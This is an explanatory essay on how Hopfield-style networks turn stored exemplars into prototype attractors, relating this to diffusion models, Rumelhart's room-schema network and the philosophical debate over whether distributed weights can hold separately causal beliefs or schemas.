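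Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern and starts in a state that matches it at 80 units. The overlap between the two, calculated as for the dog and the cat, is (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6. Each unit's input is about 0.6 times its value in the stored pattern, so the 20 wrong units all switch when they are updated. The energy is roughly −(N/2) times the square of the overlap, so it falls from about −18 to −50. If the network started with only 20 units matching, it would end in the pattern's mirror image, which has the same energy.

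The proof requires the weights between any two units to be equal in both directions, a restriction that *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) also notes. If unit A copies unit B while B takes the opposite of A's value, the two will keep switching forever. With the Hebb rule and unrelated patterns, the network can hold only about 14 patterns per 100 units before they interfere too much for it to retrieve them.

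### How exemplars give way to their majority

Exemplars of one category are correlated, so they interfere much sooner than unrelated patterns do. Suppose the network stores n exemplars of one prototype, each made by reversing each element of the prototype with probability p. On average, an exemplar's overlap with the prototype is then m = 1 − 2p, and the overlap between two exemplars is m². The calculation below assumes that the reversals are independent, that the network stores nothing else, and that it is large enough for every overlap to be close to its average.

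Put the network into the state of one exemplar, A. The input to any unit is a sum of votes, in which each stored exemplar votes for its own value at that unit with a weight equal to its overlap with the current state. A's own vote has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of m². At an element where A differs from the prototype, the other exemplars mostly have the prototype's value, so each opposes A by m on average. The average support for keeping A's value is therefore

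1 − (n − 1) · m² · m = 1 − (n − 1)(1 − 2p)³

With p = 0.2, m is 0.6 and its cube is 0.216. The support for the average oddity is 0.14 with five exemplars and −0.08 with six, so with six or more, the other exemplars override it.

Some oddities become unstable sooner as exemplars are added. With four exemplars, if only A has an oddity, the other three all count against it, and its support is 1 − 3 × 0.36 = −0.08. A alone has about 51% of its oddities (0.8³), so in a large network no exemplar is completely stable once there are four. With three exemplars, the lowest support is 1 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28, so every oddity is stable.

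What happens next is easiest to follow with seven exemplars, treating each sweep through the units as a single step. In the first sweep, A loses the oddities that it shares with at most one of the other six, which make up 66% of the total. The state's overlap with A is now about 0.74, and its overlap with each of the others has risen from 0.36 to 0.57. A's vote therefore counts for only 1.3 times as much as anyone else's, and in the second sweep every unit goes over to the majority. The resulting state overlaps equally with all seven exemplars. Their votes then have equal weights, which keeps the majority in place. (With an even number of exemplars, some elements are tied.)

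The attractor is thus the element-by-element majority of the exemplars. Like the average of a learner's dot patterns, it gets closer to the experimenter's prototype as the sample grows. With p = 0.2, a single exemplar differs from the prototype at 20% of elements, the majority of seven exemplars at 3.3%, and the majority of fifteen at 0.4%.

The majority state also becomes stable before the exemplars stop being stable. With three exemplars, the energy per unit is −0.69 in the majority state and −0.63 in each exemplar, so all four are minima and the majority state is the deepest. Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, describe the same sequence for what they call archetypes. At first each example has its own minimum, then new minima form nearer to the archetype, and eventually only these remain. They calculated that the network's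 state becomes closer to the archetype than to the examples when the number of examples exceeds (1 + m)/m, which is 2.7 for p = 0.2. This agrees with the arithmetic for three exemplars, where the majority state overlaps the prototype by 0.79 and each exemplar by 0.68.

They found the same threshold in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that learns its weights gradually from examples instead of having them set by a formula. The result therefore depends less on Hopfield's formula, although they gave the machine exactly one hidden unit for each archetype and specified which unit to use.

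### Many prototypes at once

McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, worked out when a prototype remains stable alongside other patterns. In their formula, n exemplars support each element of the prototype with strength n(1 − 2p)². The other patterns interfere at random, with a standard deviation of √(K/N), where K is the total number of stored patterns. A unit is wrong when the interference outweighs the support.

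If n is 1 and p is 0, the formula becomes the usual one for storing a single pattern. At the usual capacity of 0.138 patterns per unit, the support is about 2.7 standard deviations and 0.36% of the units start out wrong. If many more units than this start out wrong, the errors tend to spread from unit to unit until the pattern is lost.

The formula implies that a few similar exemplars can outweigh many unrelated patterns. In a network of 250 units that also stores 1,000 random patterns, about 29 times its normal capacity, a support of 2.7 standard deviations requires about 11 exemplars when p is 0.15 and 34 when p is 0.3.

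McAlister and colleagues tested this case with a single prototype in a 250-unit network. In each experiment they started the network 100,000 times from noisy copies of the prototype and recorded its final state. With 1,000 random patterns and few exemplars, the most common final state was far from the prototype, even for p = 0.15. As they added exemplars, this distance fell almost to zero in every condition, and the proportion of starts that ended in the most common state rose towards one. The network needed more exemplars when the exemplars were noisier or there were more random patterns.

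They then stored exemplars of many prototypes together. With one prototype for every 20 units, the attractors lay very close to the prototypes and captured nearly all the starting states, even when the exemplars were noisy. With one prototype for every two units, no prototypes formed and extra exemplars did not help. Just below the expected limit of 0.138 prototypes per unit, the network formed prototypes from fairly clean exemplars, but when the noise p was 0.3 or more, the attractors were far from the prototypes. Extra exemplars increased the share of starting states that an attractor captured, though it never reached 100%.

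McAlister and colleagues put the shortfall from their theory down to small networks and limited numbers of exemplars. The theory also treats all patterns outside the category as random, and this is wrong when they are exemplars of other prototypes. Such exemplars resemble one another, so their interference tends to push in the same direction instead of cancelling. If there are P prototypes with n exemplars each, allowing for this resemblance changes the ratio of support to interference from m² · √n · √(N/P) to

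√(N/P) · √( n m⁴ / (1 + (n − 1) m⁴) )

The first expression grows without limit as n rises, so enough exemplars should rescue any number of prototypes. The second levels off at √(N/P), the ratio for P single patterns stored without noise. That explains why extra exemplars were no use to the overloaded network. It also explains the importance of noise near the limit. With 50 exemplars per prototype, the corrected capacity is 0.134 prototypes per unit for p = 0.1 but only 0.078 for p = 0.3, and getting back to 0.126 at the higher noise would take 400 exemplars each. (This counts only interference between categories, so the true figures will be a little lower.)

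### How many exemplars a concept needs

The term n m⁴ in the corrected ratio means that the number of exemplars needed grows as 1/m⁴. Agliari and colleagues found the same scaling using statistical physics for networks in which the number of archetypes grows in proportion to the number of units. For a single archetype, they found 1/m². The difference is large when exemplars are poor. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 halves m, which multiplies the number of exemplars needed by four for a single archetype and by sixteen when there are many. In *Supervised Hebbian Learning* (2022), where the network is told which exemplars belong together, the number grows only as 1/m².

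Physicists had been working on the question since about 1990. Fontanari (1990), in *Generalization in a Hopfield network*, calculated the smallest number of examples a network needs to begin representing a large set of concepts, and showed that mixture states, which combine several stored patterns, are crucial to this process. The majority state is one such mixture. Until then, mixtures had mostly been seen as a defect, because a memory that returns a blend of two unrelated patterns has failed. But a blend of seven exemplars of one category can approximate the category's prototype.

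Simulations soon supported the idea of a threshold. Miranda (1991), in *Generalization in the Hopfield model*, found that the critical number of examples rises linearly with the number of patterns to be learned, as the theory of Agliari and colleagues also implies. But he found that it rises exponentially with noise, while they found a power law. The two may be hard to tell apart over a limited range of noise levels.

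Results also differ on whether a concept forms suddenly. Branchtein and Arenzon (1992), in *Categorization and generalization in the Hopfield model*, observed an abrupt (first-order) transition from retrieving examples to retrieving concepts. Agliari and colleagues derived a second-order transition, in which the network's overlap with the archetype grows continuously from zero. Their result applies in the limit where the number of examples grows without bound and each becomes almost pure noise, so the transition could still be abrupt with a moderate number of fairly clean examples.

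### Sharper memories

Hopfield's network treats a weak resemblance as worth something, and this is why exemplars merge so readily. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield published a generalisation, the dense associative memory, that can discount weak resemblances. Its energy is

E = −Σ F( Σ x_i s_i )

where the inner sum compares the current state with one stored memory, the outer sum runs over the memories, and F raises positive numbers to a power k. When k is 2, the model behaves like the original network. Each memory's vote now has a weight proportional to its overlap with the state raised to the power k − 1, so a higher k concentrates the decision in the closest memories. At k = 4 the votes depend on the cube of the similarity, the same rule that Hintzman used in MINERVA 2.

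A sharper memory needs more stored exemplars to form a prototype. For any k, the earlier calculation gives an exemplar's oddity an average support of 1 − (n − 1) · m^(2k−1). With p = 0.2, this turns negative at 6 exemplars when k is 2, at 14 when k is 3 and at 37 when k is 4. *Dense Hebbian neural networks* (2022), which gives a fuller analysis, also reports that a higher power weakens the archetype's attraction unless the number of examples rises too.

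Krotov and Hopfield nevertheless described a shift towards prototypes as k increases. The two results are compatible because the memories in Krotov and Hopfield's network were not stored exemplars. According to McAlister and colleagues, Krotov and Hopfield started with random memories and used backpropagation to adjust them until the network could classify handwritten digits. When k was small, the memories came to hold features that many digits share, and many memories contributed to each answer. When k was large, the network classified a new digit mainly by using one memory, which looked like a prototype.

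This follows from what training rewards. A memory has to resemble a whole digit if it decides the answer almost alone, but not if many partial matches can add up to the right answer. In a later experiment, Krotov and Hopfield started from random noise and altered it until the network classified it with extreme confidence. For small k the images still looked like speckled noise, but at a k of about 30 people could recognise them as digits. At that k, the network's confidence therefore depended on the input having the overall form of a digit, so the prototypes were more than a by-product visible in the weights.

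McAlister and colleagues use "prototype" to mean a state that was not stored but emerges from the sum of many exemplars, while Krotov and Hopfield use it to mean one of the network's memories. The second kind should be much easier to remove, since an experimenter could delete that memory and leave the rest alone.

### Image generators as memories

Since then, physicists and computer scientists have applied the same ideas to diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns by removing noise added to its training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step the network calculates which small change would make the noisy image more probable, and that change can be read as a step downhill in energy.

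*Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a model fits its training set perfectly, its energy has almost the same form as that of one kind of dense associative memory. The training images correspond to the memories, and the amount of noise determines how sharply the model separates them. For example, if there are two training images at a distance of 2 from each other and the noise has a standard deviation above 1, the energy has a single minimum at their average, which matches neither image. Below 1, this minimum splits into two, which approach the training images as the noise falls to zero. A perfectly fitted model would therefore always end by copying a training image, so a trained network can end with a new image only if its fit is imperfect.

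Pham and colleagues first trained small models on points from a circle. With two training points, the model's energy had minima at those points. With nine, it also had minima where there were no training points, and with 1,000, the low-energy region was the whole circle. The average of all the points is the centre of the circle, where no training point lies and the energy is high. The model trained on 1,000 points had therefore extracted a general pattern but not a prototype. The pattern is closer to a schema, since it describes how one coordinate limits the other.

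They next trained models on four collections of real images (handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects and animals, and churches), using 38 training-set sizes from two images up to the full collection. From each model they generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They called an image memorised if it nearly duplicated a training image, spurious if it duplicated other generated images but no training image, and generalised if it duplicated neither. They reasoned that a model that keeps producing the same new image must have an attractor there. One spurious image showed a shirt with one sleeve, though the training shirts had two sleeves or none.

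As the training sets grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common. Spurious images were most frequent around the transition between the two. Pham and colleagues also added noise to finished images and measured how much noise the model could remove and still return to the same image. By this measure, memorised images had the largest basins of attraction (the regions from which a network returns to a given state), followed by spurious images, and generalised images had basins of almost zero size.

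The sequence partly resembles what happens in a Hopfield network. In both, the training examples stop being attractors when there are too many of them, and new attractors form. In a Hopfield network with one category, the new attractor is the majority, and more exemplars only make it stronger, whereas in the image models the new attractors are temporary and give way to a continuous range of images with no strong attractors. Pham and colleagues also do not claim that the spurious images are mixtures of training images. Their evidence from Stable Diffusion, a commercial-scale model, is suggestive at most, because it consists of a few hand-picked images whose energy surfaces have roughly the expected shapes.

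### Does an attractor pull?

Each unit in a Hopfield network adds up its own inputs and takes the sign of the total. Nothing in the network computes the energy or responds to a distant minimum. The weights determine where all the attractors are, so nobody can move an attractor while keeping the weights fixed. In that sense, an attractor is a summary of what the weights will do from many different starting states, not an additional force that pulls activity towards it.

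An experimenter can still test the claims in such a summary. Starting the network from many states and recording where it ends is an intervention on its activity, and it distinguishes an attractor from a state that is merely stable. A state is stable if no unit would change once the network is in it, but a stable state can attract almost none of the states around it. McAlister and colleagues ran the network from 100,000 starts in each experiment and showed that prototypes do attract nearby states.

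Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, started networks of up to 8,192 units at the archetype itself and let them settle. This establishes that stable states lie close to the archetype, but not how far away a network can start and still settle into them. The states also differed in ways barely reflected in their distance from the archetype. Some overlapped equally with all four exemplars in a category, some overlapped most with one, and others matched three but not the fourth.

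Once the network has reached the prototype, its activity is a distinct internal state that also plays a causal role, because it governs what the network does next. Each unit keeps its value because of the inputs it gets from the others. If an experimenter reverses a few units, the rest restore them, but reversing enough units moves the network to a different state.

But measuring a basin doesn't change the schema. To find out whether the schema itself matters, the experimenter has to change the weights that produce it. In the network with seven exemplars and p = 0.2, this can be done by subtracting the prototype's average contribution from every weight. That contribution is 7 × 0.36 = 2.52 times what storing the prototype once would have added. Before the change, a large network that starts in exemplar A settles into a state that matches the prototype at 97% of its units and A at 81%. After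 the change, the same calculation gives a state that matches the prototype at 77% and A at 87%. The prototype is no longer stable, since 42% of its units would switch. Subtracting an unrelated random pattern of the same strength would have almost no effect.

So removing the schema brings back some of the individual detail that it had overridden, as it should. The change would barely affect an unrelated category, whose exemplars hardly overlap with the subtracted pattern. Whether the exemplars themselves survive depends on how far they are from the prototype. At the elements where an exemplar matches the prototype, its average support after the subtraction is 1 − m³. This is 0.78 for p = 0.2, but only 0.33 for an exemplar that differs in one element out of sixteen, as Rover did. A Hopfield network's schema is therefore fairly separable from exemplars that differ a lot from it, but much less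 so from typical ones.

Other changes to the weights have had similarly selective results. Benedetti and colleagues describe work on "unlearning", a procedure that weakens mixture states. If it stops at the right moment, it removes mixtures of different categories but keeps mixtures within a category, which then merge into broader attractors centred on the archetypes. They also compare an established learning rule with their own. The established rule cancels the exact correlations among the stored exemplars, and the network then keeps each exemplar separately and forms no attractor for the archetype. Their rule cancels only the correlations expected on average, and attractors appear closer to the archetype than to any exemplar. Both rules use the same exemplars, so the difference must come from the weights.

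The corresponding evidence is missing for diffusion models. Pham and colleagues varied the number of training images, which changes every weight in the model, so the spurious states and the new images could be separate effects of that change. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), which develops the same account, says it does not prove spurious states to be "the causal driver of generalization". A direct test would be to remove some of those states from a trained model and check whether it produces fewer new images.

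## A network of room schemas, and the dispute over causes in shared weights

The patterns in a Hopfield network are lists of plus and minus ones that need not stand for anything. In 1986 Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, described a similar network whose units stand for the contents of rooms. (PDP is parallel distributed processing, their name for computing with many simple units at once.) They used the network to explain what a schema is, and concluded that it is not a stored object. Philosophers soon argued about whether anything in such a network could count as a separate cause.

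### Eighty descriptions of rooms

The network has 40 units, one for each of 40 descriptors such as "oven", "bed", "walls" and "very small". None of the descriptors names a type of room. Rumelhart and colleagues asked two people to imagine an office and judge whether each descriptor was true of it. The two then did the same for a living room, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, and repeated the cycle until they had produced 16 descriptions of each type of room, or 80 in all. The researchers did not regard this as a formal experiment, and they altered the data slightly to bring out certain points.

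They could have trained the network on these descriptions. Instead they calculated each weight directly from how often two descriptors, i and j, occurred together:

w_ij = ln [ P(both) · P(neither) / ( P(only i) · P(only j) ) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and each P is a proportion of the 80 descriptions. The weight measures how much higher or lower the odds of one descriptor are when the other is present than when it is absent.

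If 14 of the rooms have both a stove and a sink, 60 have neither, 2 have only a stove and 4 have only a sink, the weight is ln(14 × 60 / (2 × 4)) = ln 105, or about 4.7. If a descriptor is equally common in rooms with and without the other, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the weight is zero. Two descriptors that never occur together would get a weight of minus infinity, so Rumelhart and colleagues assumed that everything occurs with a probability of at least 0.00001. If beds and ovens each appeared in 16 rooms but never in the same one, their weight would be ln(0.00001 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.2)), or about −8.8.

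Each unit also has a bias, a constant input of ln[P(on)/P(off)]. For a descriptor that is true of 16 rooms out of 80, the bias is ln(16/64), or about −1.4, so the unit stays off unless other units support it.

### From an oven to a kitchen

Activations run from 0 to 1, and the units update one at a time. A unit moves towards 1 if its total input is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Because the weight between each pair of units is the same in both directions, the updates increase the network's "goodness", which is Hopfield's energy with the sign reversed, until no small change can increase it further.

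To start a run, the experimenter clamps a descriptor, which means holding its unit at 1. Rumelhart and colleagues clamped "ceiling" in every run, to indicate that the subject was a room, and added one other descriptor. With "oven" clamped, the network first turned on "coffee cup" weakly, followed by "sink" and "refrigerator". It then settled on "small" and added "toaster" and "coffeepot". It finished with 15 descriptors on, which together describe its default kitchen: a small room with a ceiling, walls, a window, drapes, a clock, a telephone, an oven, a stove, a refrigerator, a sink, a cupboard, a toaster, a coffeepot and a coffee cup.

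Clamping "desk", "bathtub", "sofa" or "bed" instead produced a default office, bathroom, living room or bedroom. Forty on-off units have 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion, but from a single clamped descriptor the network reached only these five. With "bed" clamped, it can't reach the kitchen because goodness dips between the starting state and the kitchen, and the network only moves to states of higher goodness.

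The five units for size inhibit one another, so they act like a slot that takes one value. The default bathroom is very small, the kitchen small, the bedroom medium, the office large and the living room very large. When Rumelhart and colleagues clamped "bed" and "sofa" together, the network settled on what they called a large, fancy bedroom, with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. Large is not the default size for a bedroom or a living room, so the network had not simply retrieved one of the two. Clamping "bed" and "large" also produced a bedroom with a fireplace.

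Some descriptors form smaller groups within the larger ones. For example, the default office has no window. Adding only a window or only drapes lowers its goodness, while adding both gives a state almost as good as the original. Some rooms blend more easily than others. Mixtures of bedroom, office and living room all have fairly high goodness, but some mixtures of bedroom, kitchen and bathroom have goodness below zero.

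### "Schemata are not things"

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to build schemas as explicit data structures. Marvin Minsky called his version a frame, and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson called theirs a script. Each had slots with default values, so a programmer had to decide in advance what belonged to the schema and which parts could vary. In 1977 Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony proposed that filling one slot should change the defaults for the others, but nobody had managed to build this into a working model. The rooms network changes its defaults in this way without a special mechanism, because every active unit affects the activity of the others.

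Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that "schemata are not things". The network stores only connection strengths, and nothing among them corresponds closely to a schema. A schema forms when an input arrives and a group of mutually supporting units becomes active together. The term is useful when that support is strong, but fits less well when it is weak and the groups are looser. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore regarded talk of schemas as an approximation to a fuller account in terms of units and weights. Larger networks might need hidden units, which lie between input and output, but Rumelhart and colleagues warned against mistaking any single hidden unit for a schema.

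An experimenter might still be able to remove a schema even though the network does not store it as an object, such as a list of what kitchens contain. An inactive unit sends nothing, so the weights among "oven", "stove", "refrigerator" and "toaster" have no influence when all four are off, as they are in a typical bedroom. Setting these weights to zero would remove much of the kitchen's support without changing the bedroom's stability. The kitchen schema is therefore largely separable from the bedroom schema. But zeroing a weight that several rooms share, such as the one between "window" and "drapes", would affect all of those rooms.

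Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, developed the idea of approximation into a general account of connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. In the models he had in mind, the numbers stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky argued that such a network satisfies many soft constraints at once. At a higher level it may look as if it is applying one strict rule after another, but its behaviour will sometimes depart from those rules. In the rooms network, for example, "bedrooms are medium-sized" describes the run that starts from "bed" but fails when "sofa" is also on. The network contains no rule about bedrooms, and the same weights produce both results.

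An approximate description can still identify a real cause. Engineers cite the load on a bridge to explain why it fell, although "load" summarises the behaviour of many atoms. Smolensky's account leaves open whether schemas are real causes, as loads are, or only a convenient way of talking.

### The argument from shared weights

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky, Stich argued that if the project succeeded, its consequences might be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested. Two years later, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave the full argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if certain networks are the right model of human memory, there are no such things as beliefs. They did not argue that the networks are the right model.

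The argument starts from the common-sense view that each belief is a separate state that has a meaning and can cause actions and other beliefs. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. On this view, one belief can also be active while another is idle. In the main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau, who believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to this conclusion, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

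The next premise is that some networks contain no such states. It applies only to networks that spread their information across many weights and have hidden units with no nameable meaning. The modeller must also intend the network as an account of thinking itself, not just of the machinery that carries it out. The rooms network is not a clear case, because each of its units has a name. If a network that meets these conditions is the best account of memory, then nothing in memory fits the common-sense description of a belief.

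Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, as an illustration. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights and five biases if each layer connects fully to the next. They trained it by backpropagation to judge 16 propositions, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

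Many weights and all the hidden units take part each time the network judges a proposition, and each weight contributes to judgments of many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition played a role in a given answer. They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Two such versions of a traditional model, which stores each proposition as a separate entry, would differ by one entry. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no identifiable part of B held the new proposition.

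Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the units and weights of these networks have nothing in common that could be used to state a scientific law. But in common-sense psychology, everyone who believes that dogs have fur counts as alike in a way that helps to predict what they will do.

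Smolensky had compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues preferred a comparison with caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Molecular motion explained heat better, and it was so unlike a fluid that scientists concluded that caloric did not exist. But a better theory doesn't always show that what the older one described doesn't exist. As *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out, quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday belief in tables and chairs, but it does not imply that there are none.

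Stich himself came to doubt this last step. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he argued that proving common-sense psychology wrong about beliefs would not prove that beliefs do not exist. Whether they exist depends on how wrong a theory can be about something and still refer to it, and he thought this question probably had no determinate answer in such cases. His doubt does not affect the premise about networks, which is the part of the argument that matters for schemas.

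### How much do the seventeen propositions share?

The codes that Ramsey and colleagues gave their propositions show how far the sharing goes. Each code has eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, and each digit sets one input unit on or off. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Proposition | Animal | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fleas | 11000011 | 00111111 |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 |
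| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 |
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 |

All the animal codes begin with 11, so the weights from the first two input units affect every judgment. The seventh and eighth units are on only for dogs, so their weights affect only the judgments about the six dog propositions.

"Dogs have fur" is thoroughly entangled with other propositions. If we add the codes for "Dogs have fleas" and "Dogs have fins" digit by digit and subtract the code for "Dogs have legs", the result is exactly the code for "Dogs have fur". Since a hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, its total for "Dogs have fur" must always equal its totals for fleas and fins minus its total for legs. No change to the weights into the hidden layer can alter that total and leave the totals for the other 15 propositions as they were. (A more complicated change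 might still reverse this one answer, because the other outputs only have to stay above 0.9 or below 0.1.)

The seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", is different because "eggs" is the only property whose code turns on the ninth and tenth input units. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the sending unit's activity, so it never adjusted the eight weights from these units while training Network A. An experimenter could therefore freeze everything else in Network A and train only those eight weights on the new proposition. These weights can push each hidden unit as close to 0 or 1 as necessary, so the output can go at least as high as it does for any other true proposition. The network would learn the new fact without any change to its other 16 answers, and resetting the eight weights would erase the fact.

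Ramsey and colleagues instead trained the whole of Network B on all 17 propositions, which spread the changes across its weights. But two networks trained on identical propositions from different random starting weights would also differ in many places, so widespread differences are weak evidence about where the new fact is stored. The example does not refute their general argument, since they could have chosen a code for "eggs" that overlapped with the rest. But it shows that separability depends on how far the patterns overlap, so we cannot rule it out just because a network stores many things in one set of weights.

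### Structure in the hidden units

One reply is that Ramsey and colleagues looked for beliefs at the wrong level. Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good high-level description can group mechanisms that differ physically. Common-sense psychology might do this even if it picks out no discrete states in any individual's processing. Two networks with quite different weights might then share something important.

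Cluster analysis is one way to look for it. A researcher records the hidden units' activity for each input, groups the most similar patterns, then repeatedly merges the groups to form a tree. Krebs (2005) describes the best-known example in *Models of Cognition*. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman presented short sentences to a network one word at a time. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which words were alike. After training, the hidden patterns fell into nouns and verbs, and within these into smaller groups such as humans, large animals and things to eat.

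Krebs objected that such an analysis finds only what was already in the training data. Elman had generated his sentences from 15 templates and 13 classes of words, so it is no surprise that the analysis recovered those classes. The objection is fair if the clusters are meant as evidence about human minds. It matters much less to the question of what goes on inside the network, because a regularity learned from the data may still help cause the network's answers.

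It may also have no effect on them. Like a successful probe, a clear cluster shows only that the hidden units carry a distinction, which the network may not use. In Network A, for example, the hidden patterns for dogs and fish could lie far apart and still give the output unit the same weighted sum.

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief could be a pattern of hidden activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages of full activity), and that pattern might be the belief that dogs have fur. They objected that beliefs last. A person may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today. People also hold countless beliefs at once, while a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. This is a good reason not to identify beliefs with activity patterns,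 but it doesn't count against schemas as Rumelhart and colleagues described them, since those exist only while the network is using them.

### Which belief did it?

Clark also proposed a test, which Stich sets out in his reply, for whether a particular belief caused an action. The test asks whether the person would still have acted without the belief. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, only the belief about the crash was a cause, and nobody needs to find either belief in a separate part of her brain to reach that conclusion.

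Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau concluded that the butler was lying because of his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich pointed out that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that could lead to the same conclusion.

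The same problem arises when an experiment removes one part of a network and another part can do its job. The standard remedy is to prevent the backup from becoming active. If Clouseau had lacked the belief about the train, and the belief about the hotel had stayed idle as it actually did, he would not have reached his conclusion. This test gives the right answer, but it requires changing one belief while holding the other fixed, and the original question was whether a network with shared weights allows that.

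Even the simpler version requires deciding what the network would be like without the belief. An experimenter could retrain it with that proposition left out, or make the smallest change to the finished weights that reverses one answer. The two procedures may affect different things, so the test may give different results for the retrained network and the edited one. Clark's proposal is most useful when the results agree.

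### Separate effects from the same weights

Forster and Saidel say in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* that the argument assumes that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too. They offered a concrete counterexample.

The assumption can fail even in a network with two input units and one output unit. Suppose the network should produce 3 when the inputs are (1, 1) and 1 when they are (1, −1). With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, the Hebb rule adds (1.5, 1.5) to the weights for the first pairing and (0.5, −0.5) for the second, which makes them (2, 1). The inputs (1, 1) then produce 2 + 1 = 3, and (1, −1) produce 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights contribute to both outputs, and each stores some information about both pairings.

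Removing the second pairing's contribution returns the weights to (1.5, 1.5). The inputs (1, 1) still produce 3, and the inputs (1, −1) now produce 0. The second pairing therefore had no net effect on the response to (1, 1), even though that response used the weights that stored it. Its contributions through the two connections, +0.5 and −0.5, cancelled out. So we can tell which stored pairing caused the output, even though the network stores both in the same weights.

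No single connection belongs to either pairing, so the storage is distributed in the usual sense. A defender of the original argument might deny this because the two pairings occupy separate directions in the space of possible weights, but that would change what "distributed" means. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that discovering a hidden system of separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a system was likely.

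The example works because the two input patterns have zero overlap, calculated as it was for the dog and the cat. If the second pairing used (1, 0) instead, any change it made to the first weight would also affect the response to (1, 1). A different learning rule can sometimes correct for this kind of overlap, but the entangled codes for fleas, fins, legs and fur make an exact correction impossible in the first layer. The counterexample refutes the claim that shared weights can never have separate effects, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do in a trained network.

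Anyone who looks for the separate effects in individual units may miss them. Green argued in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that the parts of a connectionist model have no specific function. In Green's comparison, removing a rule from a traditional model of grammar causes a predictable kind of error, but a network would probably work just as well without its unit 123. Green was right that a single unit often has no function of its own, but a combination of weights can have one. In the two-pairing network, deleting either connection damages both responses, whereas subtracting (0.5, −0.5) from the weights removes one pairing and leaves the other intact.

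### Explaining without the details

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a defense of higher-level explanations that doesn't depend on finding a separate part. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Some particular molecules struck the glass hard enough to break it. If those had missed, others would have done it, because water at that temperature always contains enough fast molecules. The temperature ensured that some molecules would break the glass, though it didn't strike the glass itself. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain events happen in the machine without being one of them.

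A room schema can explain things in the same way. If the experimenter clamps "oven", the toaster unit turns on because it receives input from the oven, sink, refrigerator and other units. If the experimenter clamps "stove" instead, the inputs arrive in a different order and with different strengths, but the toaster unit should still turn on. A weight-by-weight account of either run would miss that both starting points lead the network to the same kitchen state.

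Explanations that cite a higher-level property of a network can be empty. A network that answers "true" to "Dogs have fur" has weights that ensure it will answer "true", but saying so doesn't explain the answer. To avoid this, the property has to be identifiable apart from the effect it explains. For example, a researcher could identify the kitchen state from runs that start with "oven" and then use it to predict the results of runs that start with "stove" or "sink".

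On Woodward's account of causes, the temperature is a cause of the cracking because heating or cooling the water changes whether the flask cracks. This depends on the method of heating making no difference, so that a gas flame and an electric ring that bring the water to the same temperature have the same effect. Schemas may not meet this condition. An experimenter could weaken the kitchen schema by reducing the weights around "oven" or those around "sink". If the two changes altered the defaults in different ways, "weakening the kitchen schema" would not pick out one specific intervention, and the schema would be a poor candidate for a cause.

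Program explanation does not show which belief Clouseau used. Knowing that his memory was bound to produce his conclusion does not identify the belief, just as knowing the temperature of the water does not identify the molecules that broke the glass. Ramsey and colleagues raised a similar objection to the suggestion, which they credited in part to Jackson, that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity. Network A has all its dispositions all the time, and they saw no way to say that one was at work on a given occasion while another was not. The two-pairing network is an exception, because one can calculate how much each stored pairing contributes to each answer.

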